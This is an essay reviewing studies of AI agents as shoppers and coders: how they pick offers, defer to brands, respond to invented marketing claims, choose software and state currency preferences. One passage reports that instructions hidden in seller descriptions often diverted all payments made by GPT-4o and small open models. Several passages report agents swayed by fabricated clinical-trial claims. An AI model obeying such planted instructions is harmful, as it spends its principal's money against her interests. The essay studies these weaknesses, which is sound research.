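Sellers may also have agents of their own, which answer questions and make offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets of this kind with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain is

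U = V × F − P

where V is what it is worth to her to have her request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order includes everything she asked for and 0 if it doesn't. If she wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, she has paid P for nothing.

When the agents saw only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. In a more realistic search, where the agents wrote their own queries, the stronger models still did better than buying the cheapest matching menu items without checking the amenities.

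Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. This counts against Collison's argument that agents will reward quality, which relies on agents comparing far more options than people do.

Part of the reason may be that the agents hardly waited for other proposals. Every model accepted the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o accepted it every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 with contractors, which accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored businesses that replied quickly but showed almost no preference for those that came first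 in the search results.

If the offers are equally good, a customer whose agent accepts the first one loses nothing and saves time. People often accept the first offer too, and Bansal and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether agents do it more. The customer is worse off when a better offer would have arrived a moment later. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting the first offer contributed to the losses with long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. If agents choose this way, businesses would do better to invest in faster replies than in better food.

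It is unclear whether current models still do this. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and there seems to be no published retest on 2026 models. More reasoning might help, as it did with the effect of position in Wadi and Ma's sessions. The market's designers could also solve much of the problem without better models by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

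Newer models seemed better at resisting dishonest sellers. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses invent awards or reviews, spread rumours about competitors' hygiene, or hide instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while hidden instructions often diverted all the payments that GPT-4o and two small open models made.

### Agents and people facing the same choices

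In the December 2025 revision of their study, Allouah and colleagues call agent-run markets "volatile and fundamentally different from human-centric commerce". The Gemini update supports the claim that they are volatile. Showing that they are fundamentally different requires a comparison with people, which the October 2025 version of the study did not include.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 50 pairs of similar products to both 17 models and 30 people recruited online. In some trials, one product had an extra line of text, such as a claim that it was a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

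| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5 | 62 | 47 |
| Lower price | 9 | 25 | 33 |
| Seen first | 4 | 17 | −9 |
| Extra line of text | 10 | 13 | 37 |

Only the extra line had a statistically significant effect on people. Agents relied far more on ratings, which added at least 30 points for 14 of the 17 models. When the two products had the same rating, GPT-5's preference for the cheaper one grew from 25 to 76 points. Many models seem to have compared ratings first and used price mainly to settle ties. The size of a gap mattered little, so a slightly better rating could decide a sale almost as well as a much better one. Agents applied users' stated preferences in a similarly crude way. When an agent read that its user was on a tight budget, it chose almost entirely on price.

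The gap between agents and people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The human figures are averages across 30 people with different tastes. If half of them reliably bought the cheaper product and the other half the more expensive one, price would appear to have no effect, even though it decided every purchase. A single model making the same choice repeatedly has no such differences to average out.

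The evidence that agents are easier to persuade than people is also mixed. In the trials that included people, the extra line moved nine of the 17 models less than it moved people. The largest effects, such as 53 points for GPT-5, came from pairs of products with matching prices and ratings, which Cherep and colleagues did not show to people. People might also have been swayed by a Wirecutter recommendation when choosing between such similar products.

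The agents' reliance on ratings is a more convincing case of divergence. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. An informed buyer would therefore treat a small difference in ratings as weak evidence of quality, while many of these agents treated it as nearly decisive. But an agent that knows only that its principal wants a good lamp has little else to base its choice on.

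None of these experiments asked the principal whether she liked what the agent chose. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. Without a rejection rate for human sales staff or ordinary search results, we can't tell from this figure whether AI suggestions are unusually bad. People also reject most of what they see on a search page or a shop shelf, and even a rejected suggestion can help a shopper learn what she doesn't want. But if an agent that buys without asking chose the same products, many shoppers would receive things they would have turned down.

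## Whether agents favour established brands

When asked for a good face moisturiser in May 2026, ChatGPT named CeraVe, a well-known skincare brand, as the best overall. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, ask whether such answers give free promotion to brands that already dominate. The recommendation may simply have been good advice. ChatGPT was deferring to the brand only if its other information about the products did not favour CeraVe, and even then the shopper might be happy with the result.

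### Three explanations of deference

An agent that defers to established brands may be faithfully serving the person it acts for. Many people like to buy brands they know, and may be disappointed by an unfamiliar one however good it is. If this explains the deference, agents would be expected to choose much as the people they act for would, and to give different advice to a shopper who says she doesn't care about brands.

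The agent may also be making a reasonable inference from reputation. Suppose one in 20 moisturisers from established brands irritates the skin, compared with one in ten from unknown brands. A buyer choosing between two that otherwise look the same should pick the established brand every time. So a brand that the agent picks in 100% of ties may have only a small advantage. To measure that advantage, a researcher has to find out how much better a rival product must be for the agent to choose it. If this explanation is right, the brand should matter less as the agent learns more about the product, and not at all once the agent knows that the name carries no information.

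Or agents may favour established brands only because famous names appear far more often than others in the text that models learn from. If so, agents should choose a more famous brand over a less famous one, even when the less famous one has a better reputation.

How often a name appears in training text can be a basis for inferring something about what it names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often 215 countries and territories appear in one model's training text. Larger countries tended to appear more often, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so a model that always guessed the more familiar country was larger would be right fairly often. Familiarity may be a similarly rough guide to a brand's quality.

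| Test | Faithful service | Inference from reputation | Frequency in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper says brands don't matter to her | Brand effect disappears | Brand effect remains | Brand effect remains |
| Agent learns that the names are random | Brand effect disappears | Brand effect disappears | Brand effect remains |
| Famous brand competes with a less famous, better regarded one | Depends on the shopper | Better regarded brand wins | Famous brand wins |

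Faithful service is hard to test without comparing agents with people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had agents stand in for individual shoppers and found that they often chose different products from the people they represented. Duplicates made up 45% of the agents' selections and 23% of the people's. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how large a price premium a marketing message can offset, also found that agents' responses do not simply copy people's. Faithful service is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although neither result is specifically about famous brands.

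### Ten products that differ only in name

Chu and Hou wrote listings for ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands such as PureGlow Essence. Every listing had the same active ingredients, price, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. They asked three models to recommend one of the products to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

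Any of the three explanations could account for this result. Most people would probably also choose CeraVe over PureGlow Essence at the same price. The later trials are more informative because they gave the invented brand an advantage. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real brand only 3% of the time.

Chu and Hou then varied one attribute at a time in head-to-head choices. With no advantage, the invented brand won about 5% of trials. It won 64% with a rating 0.1 stars higher, 67% with a 10% lower price and 80% with twice as many reviews. From these results they estimated that it would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher. This fits the finding by Cherep and colleagues that many agents treat a small difference in ratings as nearly decisive.

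The average combines very different results from the three models. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the much larger leads that Chu and Hou tested did not raise its share with Claude above about 43%.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer versions have replaced the other two models. The oldest model was the easiest to persuade and Claude the hardest, so it would be unwise to assume that brands matter less to newer models.

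In a further 14,395 trials, Chu and Hou varied quality, brand and position together. Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, position in the list 6.5% and brand only 1.2%. Brand's share depends on how much the products differ in quality. Products with excellent specifications came first and those with poor ones came near the bottom, whatever their brand. Among products with middling specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and the invented brands 5.6. If most moisturisers on sale are about equally good, brand will affect sales far more than it affected rankings across these trials as a whole.

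Chu and Hou repeated the main tests with USB cables and batteries because skincare might be a special case. Buyers can't judge the quality of a cream before they buy it, but cables and batteries are easier to compare. The real brands, Anker and Duracell, again won every tie among ten products. An invented brand rated 0.1 stars higher won 43% of trials against Anker and 67% against Duracell.

### What an invented clinical trial is worth

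If a small visible difference can outweigh a famous brand name, sellers have a reason to create one. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web pages or product descriptions so that AI systems are more likely to recommend them. In their second experiment, Chu and Hou kept the specifications identical and added a sales message to the invented brand's description. Without a message, the invented brand beat the real one about 4% of the time. The table shows how often it won with one.

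| Message | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Customer enthusiasm | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Comparison with pricier products | 0% | 34% | 3% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Warning of skin damage | 0% | 25% | 2% |

The clinical evidence was a sentence Chu and Hou made up, which said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had shown that it worked. On average, this sentence was worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15% discount.

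A good trial is better evidence than a familiar name, so a shopper who believed the sentence would have been right to switch. The models were wrong to treat an unsupported sentence as if it were a trial. Claude was sometimes more sceptical. When the description also claimed a Stanford partnership, a journal article and an award, Claude chose the invented brand only 9% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini chose it 93% of the time and Gemini always did.

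### When every rival makes the same claim

The third experiment went back to ten products and varied how many of the nine invented brands claimed to have clinical evidence, while the real brand never made that claim.

| Invented brands making the claim | Real brand's share of recommendations | Average share for each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |
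| 6 | 75% | 4% |
| 9 | 94% | 0.7% |

The real brand's recovery is odd if the models treated the claims as evidence of quality, because they should then have preferred all nine products with clinical evidence to the one without. Perhaps the models discounted the claims because nine brands reported such similar trials, which would be sensible. Or perhaps they respond to whatever makes a product stand out, and the claim stopped doing that once nearly every product made it. The results also differed by model. When three brands made the claim, the real brand kept 72% of recommendations with Claude and Gemini but only 22% with GPT-4o-mini.

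Chu and Hou compare this competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by doing something, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had done it. The first half of this definition fits, because an invented brand always did better by making the claim. Invented brands that made no claim while others did received none of 1,414 recommendations.

The second half fits less well. When all nine made the claim, the invented brands together got 6% of recommendations, but they would have got none if none of them had made it. They would be worse off only if the claims cost them more than those few sales were worth, for example in consultants' fees or fines for false advertising. The dilemma would be clearer among equally famous brands. If they all made the same claim, their market shares would probably stay about the same, and each would have paid for the claim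 without gaining anything.

A firm that ran a genuine clinical trial could also lose if its rivals invent trials and agents cannot tell the difference. Its evidence would win it few sales, so it would have less reason to run another trial. Collison expects agents to make reliable information about quality more valuable, but this depends on agents being able to check that information.

### The same page under a different name

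Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested newer models on real product pages. For each of 24 questions, such as which running shoes or bicycle insurance to choose, they gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek-V3.2 five pages from brands' official sites and asked the models to rank the products. On one of the five pages, they replaced every mention of the brand and product with other names and left all other words the same.

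The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its true name, where 1 is best, and 3.65 under an invented brand and product name. This drop of 0.44 places is equivalent to falling one place in nearly half of the rankings. About 0.30 of the drop came from the brand name and the rest from the product name. All four models ranked the invented brand lower, with the smallest drop for DeepSeek.

Whether the model recognises a brand at all seems to matter much more than how famous the brand is. Monaco and colleagues put the names of other real brands on the page. A better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places above a less-known one, a difference that is not statistically significant, while even the less-known brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one. This counts against frequency in training text as the explanation, because a very famous name should then have helped more than an obscure one, but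 the data leave room for a modest effect of fame.

The drop was larger for fashion and beauty (0.68 places) and insurance (0.56) than for sport and travel (about 0.27 each). Each group had only six questions, so this is weak evidence, but inference from reputation could explain part of the difference. A buyer can't tell from a web page whether a cream will suit her skin or whether an insurer will pay a claim, so reputation is more useful for those purchases than for a treadmill.

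Agents also use reputation sensibly in other ways. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached the names of different retailers to equivalent product information. Models chose the electronics chain Best Buy 51% of the time for groceries and 97% of the time for electronics. A preference for frequent names alone would not explain this difference.

But models also rely on brand names when doing so neither faithfully serves the user nor reflects a reasonable inference about the product. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave a small OpenAI model profiles of five products and told it that the brand names were random and carried no information. The same profile still reached the top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

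The name effect does not always help large companies. When Chen and Koudas revealed the brands behind profiles of home internet services, the rate at which Spectrum, a large cable company, reached the top three fell by 33 percentage points, while Google Fiber's rose by 12. The model apparently associated Spectrum with cable and marked it down on questions about fibre. These experiments suggest that models learn to infer quality from text about a brand, but cannot reliably stop when told that the inference does not apply.

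### Why rewriting worked in one study and not the other

Monaco and colleagues also tested GEO by having GPT-5.5 rewrite the page to make it better organised, more fluent or more authoritative, while another model checked that no facts had changed. The rewrites improved the page's rank by only 0.02 places on average, and the results rule out an average gain above about 0.05. In Chu and Hou's experiment, by contrast, a single sentence had raised an invented brand's success rate from about 4% to 73%.

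The main reason is that Chu and Hou added fake evidence, such as a clinical trial, which gives an agent that believes it a new reason to buy the product. Monaco and colleagues changed only the wording, presenting the same facts in a more confident tone. Chu and Hou also used short listings with identical specifications, so any new information could decide the result, while the pages in the later study described products that differed.

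This also helps explain why new product titles raised sales in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop even though they contained no invented features. A title has room for only a few facts, so a rewritten one could include a fact that the old one left out.

Much commercial GEO advice may be of little use. In a consumer market, Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations from AI search engines than pages without one. But the difference disappeared when they compared pages on the same website. The blocks had looked effective because websites that AI systems already cited often were more likely to use them. Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask did receive more citations, even compared with other pages on the same website.

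Sellers can still gain by publishing accurate information that agents need and cannot find elsewhere, and this kind of generative engine optimisation (GEO) would also help shoppers. But dishonest sellers can gain more easily by making information up, at least until agents or shops start to check it.

### Brands that agents recall for themselves

The agents in the studies so far chose from a list of products. Often, though, a shopper just asks what to buy, and the agent has to come up with the brands. To study this, Monaco and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 questions, with and without web search and a description of the shopper. They collected 19,200 answers about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy, and tracked 1,176 brands.

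The study measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for it on Google. With web search on, the engines mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Popularity did not matter when the models were comparing pages.

These figures compare the engines with an equal split between brands, not with what people buy. If the most popular fifth of brands received 2.8 times the average number of mentions, they received 56% of all mentions. In a market where the top fifth of brands make 80% of sales, the equivalent figure is four times the average. An engine could therefore favour popular brands and still spread demand more widely than shoppers do now. But sales could be more concentrated than mentions if the first brand in an answer gets most of the business.

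Web search did not reduce the bias. For each tenfold increase in Google searches for a brand, the brand appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that models write their own search queries. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were in its first search, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of the least popular. Chen and Koudas found that the model behind ChatGPT included a brand in its searches 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time otherwise.

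A different kind of search could have the opposite effect. Chu and Hou built a simple one that gave the models only the five listings, out of ten, whose wording best matched the shopper's request. When no rival used GEO, the real brand was never among those five, so the models never recommended it. Commercial search engines use many more signals, so the result mainly shows that the design of the search step can matter as much as the model's preferences.

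The effect of popularity fell by about a fifth when the question described a shopper who wanted to spend as little as possible. Some of the apparent deference to popular brands may therefore be a default that agents use when they know little about the person they are shopping for.

Older models seem to have been less responsive to the user. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025. They wrote the questions for nine kinds of user, including people on a budget and people concerned about the environment. Tesla was among the top five suggestions in about 90% of answers about electric cars, and Samsung in at least 91% of answers about smartphones. However, an agent would not necessarily buy a brand it listed in the top five, and almost any sensible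 list of five phone makers would include Samsung.

The US models also leaned towards American options. GPT-4o recommended American running shoe brands about four times as often as European ones, although four of the ten largest brands by global sales are American and three are European. Its ten most common suggestions for a weekend trip were nine US cities and Barcelona. Rienecker and colleagues asked their questions from Sweden, but in English and without mentioning a location, so the model may have treated the user as American. That would be a mistake about the user rather than a preference for American brands, although a Swedish shopper would get poor advice either way.

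### Famous brands that agents pass over

Models can also leave out large brands. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for brands in five product categories. In 1,200 answers, the models never suggested L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, Craftsman for cordless drills or Philips for coffee makers. A survey-based measure of how readily consumers think of a brand was a weak predictor of its place in the answers. Google search interest was the best predictor, which is consistent with the Italian results, because Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by Google searches.

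The models had information about the brands they left out. Craftsman appeared in 35% of answers when the request described a shopper who wanted a drill for home projects, and in 81% when the request used wording from Craftsman's own marketing. Few shoppers use marketing language, so a model can fail to mention a suitable brand even when it has all the information it needs to recommend it.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested 102 models in 42 categories and found the clearest evidence that how often models have seen a brand's name is not the main explanation. Models typically say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then to pick a favourite. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from Walmart to Aldi. If models only repeated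 the names they had seen most often, they would have recommended Nike as well.

Parikh traced the change through the training of three open models and found that it came mostly from preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. This training raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training examples contained almost no brand recommendations. Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the other AI models that judged the answers, but the evidence is partial.

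AI companies' interest in promoting their own products explains little of their models' brand preferences. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

Brooks and Singapore Airlines are established companies with good reputations, but often a smaller following than the market leader. So agents may take sales from the biggest brands without giving them to new ones. Whether this is good for shoppers depends on whether Brooks shoes suit them better than Nikes, which Parikh did not test.

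### When a better newcomer can win

Agents use brand as a tiebreaker when they choose from a list of products with comparable prices and ratings. A newcomer with a visible advantage can therefore win, at least with most of the models that Chu and Hou tested. This supports Collison's argument that agents will reward quality, although they also reward false signs of quality, such as an invented trial.

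The test also gave newcomers an unrealistic advantage, because every invented brand started with a 4.5-star rating from 5,000 reviews, while a real newcomer has few reviews or none. The models responded strongly to the number of reviews, so an established brand could keep winning because it has more of them, even if its name had no effect.

A brand becomes a barrier to entry when the agent has to come up with the options itself, because it can't choose a better product that it doesn't think of. Brand is still a barrier, though a smaller one, when the agent reads long product pages. In Monaco and colleagues' experiment, invented names did worse even though every other word on the page was the same. Web search could help a new company that other websites have written about. Chen and Koudas found that, in a market for specialised business software, ChatGPT was far more likely to name a small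 vendor when it cited an independent page that mentioned the vendor.

Suppose a new brand appears on 5% of agents' shortlists and wins 60% of the comparisons it enters, which gives it 3% of sales. Improving the product enough to win 90% of comparisons would raise its share to 4.5%. Getting onto 10% of shortlists with the same product would raise it to 6%. Collison's subsidy for quality would still exist, but this company would do better to spend its money on getting independent websites to write about it.

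## Whether agents favour established software and money

Network goods such as money and software standards are more useful when more people use them, whereas a moisturiser works just as well if nobody else buys it. A shopper whose agent holds a currency that no shop accepts can't spend it, however good the currency is in other ways. An agent therefore has a reason to choose a popular currency or standard even if, unlike the agents that use brands as tiebreakers, it doesn't favour familiar names.

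### Why a better newcomer can lose

Suppose many firms each have an agent choose between two payment systems, Old and New. New is faster, so before counting who else uses it, it is worth 14 to a firm, compared with 10 for Old. Either system is worth up to 20 more, in proportion to the share of other firms that use it. If a share x of the others use New and the rest use Old, then

value of New = 14 + 20x

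value of Old = 10 + 20(1 − x)

When nobody else uses New, it is worth 14 to a firm and Old is worth 30. An agent that serves its firm well therefore picks Old, and so does every other agent, even though New would be worth 34 to each firm if they all used it. The two systems are equally good when x, the share of firms using New, is 0.4. Below that share New loses users, and above it New gains them until every firm has switched.

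Each of these agents picks Old because its firm needs to trade with the others, not because it likes Old. A researcher who recorded only the choices could not tell whether they came from the need to trade or from a taste for established software.

The result depends on the numbers. If switching to New costs a firm 4, New needs half of the other firms to use it instead of 40%. But if switching is free and other users add at most 3 to the value of either system, New is worth 14 even with no other users, while Old is worth at most 13 even if everyone else uses it, so every agent switches at once. Agents with no taste for the familiar should therefore drop popular products quickly when switching is cheap and other people's choices matter little, and otherwise stay with them.

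### What coding agents install

Software offers a way to check this, because only some tools need support from others to work. An agent's choice of software also matters commercially, since a developer who tells a coding agent to "add a database" often ends up with whichever one the agent installs.

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-ended prompts that named no tools. Three models answered the prompts, which covered 20 categories of tool and four starter projects. Ong and Vikati could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the responses.

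In some categories the agent's choice hardly varied. It chose GitHub Actions for testing and releasing code automatically 94% of the time, and Stripe for payments 91%. In 12 categories it often wrote its own code instead of installing anything. Custom code made up 12% of all choices, but it was clearly the most common choice in only two categories, authentication (checking who a user is) and feature flags (switches that turn parts of an app on or off).

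Ong and Vikati report that the agent rarely or never chose several market leaders. It chose Redux, a popular tool for managing the data behind a web page, in none of 88 cases, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. It chose the testing tool Jest in 7 of 171 cases, and it never chose Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services in 112 decisions about where to host an app. Newer models also tended to choose newer tools. For database code in JavaScript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, released in 2019, 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, released in 2022.

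These choices may differ less from human habits than they seem to. Much of Redux's market share presumably comes from apps that developers built years ago, and no developers answered the same prompts for comparison. The starter projects had no customers, stored data or trained staff, so switching tools took almost no effort. Ong and Vikati also acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data.

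Amplifying, the researchers' company, sells products that help makers of developer tools measure and improve how coding agents find and use those tools (Amplifying 2026). This gives the company a reason to present agents' choices as important and open to influence, but that interest doesn't explain why Redux in particular should do badly.

### Newer models write more of their own code

In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both models chose custom code 21% of the time, compared with 11% to 14% for the three older models. The table shows the most common choice in six categories.

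| Task | Three older models | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and releasing code | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Managing a web page's data | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Caching (storing data for quick reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

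Some of the samples are small. Stripe's 100%, for example, comes from 21 choices.

Amplifying says that the products that kept their lead are infrastructure or have network effects, while the losers are easy to replace with a little code. The second half of this explanation fits the data better. Stripe can't be replaced with a little code, because moving money requires agreements with banks and card companies. But a shop that uses Stripe gains little from other shops using it too. The shop needs a processor that accepts the cards its customers carry, and Stripe's rivals accept them as well. So network effects can explain why agents choose a card processor, but not why they nearly always choose the same one.

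Agents also face different obstacles from developers. A developer can open an account with a supplier in minutes but might need days to write a replacement for its software, while an agent can write the code almost immediately but often can't open the account. In one response, Fable wrote that the database service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create", and built its own login system instead.

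An agent can write its own code instead of using established software because that is easier for the agent, even when the established software served the developer well. This may not suit the developer, who has to maintain the code afterwards. A home-made cache is probably fine for a small app, but a mistake in a login system could expose every user's data. Fable wrote its own authentication code in 64% of cases, and Amplifying advises developers to double-check that choice.

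Established suppliers may lose this business only temporarily. All 16 caches that Fable wrote came with a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement, for example once the app runs on more than one machine. In about a third of the custom builds across all categories, the agent named a specific product to switch to later. How much business the suppliers lose depends on whether developers follow these notes, which Amplifying did not measure.

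### Who made the agent, and where its user lives

Coding agents from different companies often favour different products. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with Claude Code in 12 categories. The two agents had the same most common choice in seven categories, but in six of those it was custom code. In the seventh, both most often chose Grafana, which collects records of what an app does.

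Some of the widest gaps between the agents involved products that their makers had bought. Codex chose Statsig, a feature-flag service acquired by its maker, OpenAI, 27% of the time, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and belongs to its maker, Anthropic, 63% of the time, compared with 13% for Codex. These gaps suggest that agents may favour their makers' products, but differences in training data could also produce them, and the figures for Bun rest on only 30 responses per agent. Amplifying later found that Dots, another OpenAI agent, builds apps on OpenAI's own platform by default.

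Chinese coding agents provide better evidence that agents respond to what others accept. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put 60 questions to two Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 5, in English and Chinese. In English, all three chose Western products about 96% of the time. In Chinese, the share of answers recommending at least one supplier from China's domestic market rose from 3% to 49% for GLM-5.2, from 1% to 33% for Kimi K3 and from 1% to 24% for Claude.

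The models' explanations were mostly about access. For example, one explanation from GLM-5.2 was that an app can't use Google Maps directly inside China. The shift was largest for text messages, maps and payments, which depend on local networks or permissions. No model named a Chinese supplier for search software in either language. A simple preference for familiar names would not produce this pattern, since all three models had the same names available in both languages.

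For payments, the models usually added Alipay and WeChat Pay to Stripe instead of replacing it. This makes sense because a seller can accept several kinds of payment at once, which makes established payment systems easier to challenge than in the game with Old and New. Every request came from an American internet address, so language was the models' only clue to the developer's market. A Chinese-speaking developer whose customers are all in Canada might get advice meant for someone in Shanghai.

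### Which money models say they prefer

Money is a clear example of a network good, since most people accept it only because they expect others to. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, published in March 2026, tested 36 models on 28 scenarios. Each model answered each scenario nine times with different settings, and another model sorted the 9,072 responses into categories.

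The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3% of responses and stablecoins in 33.2%. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The models chose government currencies and bank deposits in 8.9% of responses, and no model chose these most often. The answers depended heavily on what the money was for.

| Use | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
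| Long-term saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Everyday payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Final settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |

The Bitcoin Policy Institute has an interest in this result. One of the study's four authors used to be policy director at the Bitcoin company BTC Inc, and another describes himself as interested in integrating Bitcoin into AI agent economies. When the institute released the results, it said they suggested growing demand for Bitcoin payment infrastructure, and it told policymakers to prepare.

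Its headline finding, that models overwhelmingly prefer "digital-native money" to fiat, depends on treating stablecoins as an alternative to the dollar. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* points out that stablecoins can also count as an extension of traditional finance. An agent that holds a dollar stablecoin still sets its budget in dollars and depends on the dollar keeping its value. Stablecoins, fiat and bank money together won 42% of responses, not far behind Bitcoin.

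The institute also says that smarter models prefer Bitcoin more. It bases this mainly on Anthropic's models, where Bitcoin's share rose from 41% for Claude 3 Haiku to 91% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the share fell to 77% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose Bitcoin only 18% of the time. The company that trained a model seems to matter at least as much as the model's ability.

### How the question shapes the answer

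The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* page gives the full system prompt, which described each model as an autonomous agent managing its own resources rather than anyone else's, with no loyalty to any currency. The prompt also listed properties to consider, including censorship resistance and counterparty risk (the risk that a bank or other institution fails to pay). Bitcoin's supporters often say it does well on both. The list did not include whether shops, suppliers or tax offices would accept the money.

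Three of the seven scenarios about saving went further and set conditions that nearly rule out a bank account. One required a way to minimise dependence on any institution, one something that would survive 10 to 20 years without relying on any single institution, and one savings not tied to any country's banking system. These conditions can't explain the whole result, because even if Bitcoin was chosen in every response to these three scenarios, it must have been chosen in about 63% of the responses to the other four.

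Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the framing. Nine models ranked eight assets, including cash, bank deposits, gold and Bitcoin, but no stablecoins. When Wu asked which were most reliable as money, Bitcoin's average rank was 5.0. When the same models ranked the assets from the viewpoint of an autonomous economic agent, its average rank was 1.2, and it never fell below third. Bitcoin also ranked high, at 1.5, for a crisis in which a government restricts moving money abroad.

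A model's stated choice of money is therefore not fixed, which fits wider doubts about whether models have stable preferences. An asset's name hardly affected its ranking. When Wu gave an invented asset called "Bitstone" Bitcoin's properties, the models ranked it about where they had ranked Bitcoin. Legal tender status, government backing and ease of sale generally raised an asset's ranking, although Wu could not separate their effects.

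The autonomous framing makes some sense for an agent with no owner. Software can't normally open a bank account in its own name, so such an agent might sensibly hold something that doesn't require one. But an agent that buys groceries or office supplies already has access to its principal's money, and its principal may not want savings that can lose half their value in a year. The institute says the framing may have influenced its results and that the results do not predict real-world adoption.

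### What agents actually pay with

The best public records of agents' payments come from x402, a system for paying for data and other online services. When a program requests something, the seller's server replies with a price, the program signs a payment, and an intermediary records it on a public blockchain. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) traced $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. About 99.6% of the value was in USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar.

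The record is little evidence that agents reject Bitcoin, or of what they prefer more generally, because none of the three blockchains is Bitcoin's and nearly every seller asks for USDC. A developer who wants an agent to use these services has to give it USDC, even if the agent would have chosen something else in a survey. The record does show how strongly the choice of money is limited by what sellers accept.

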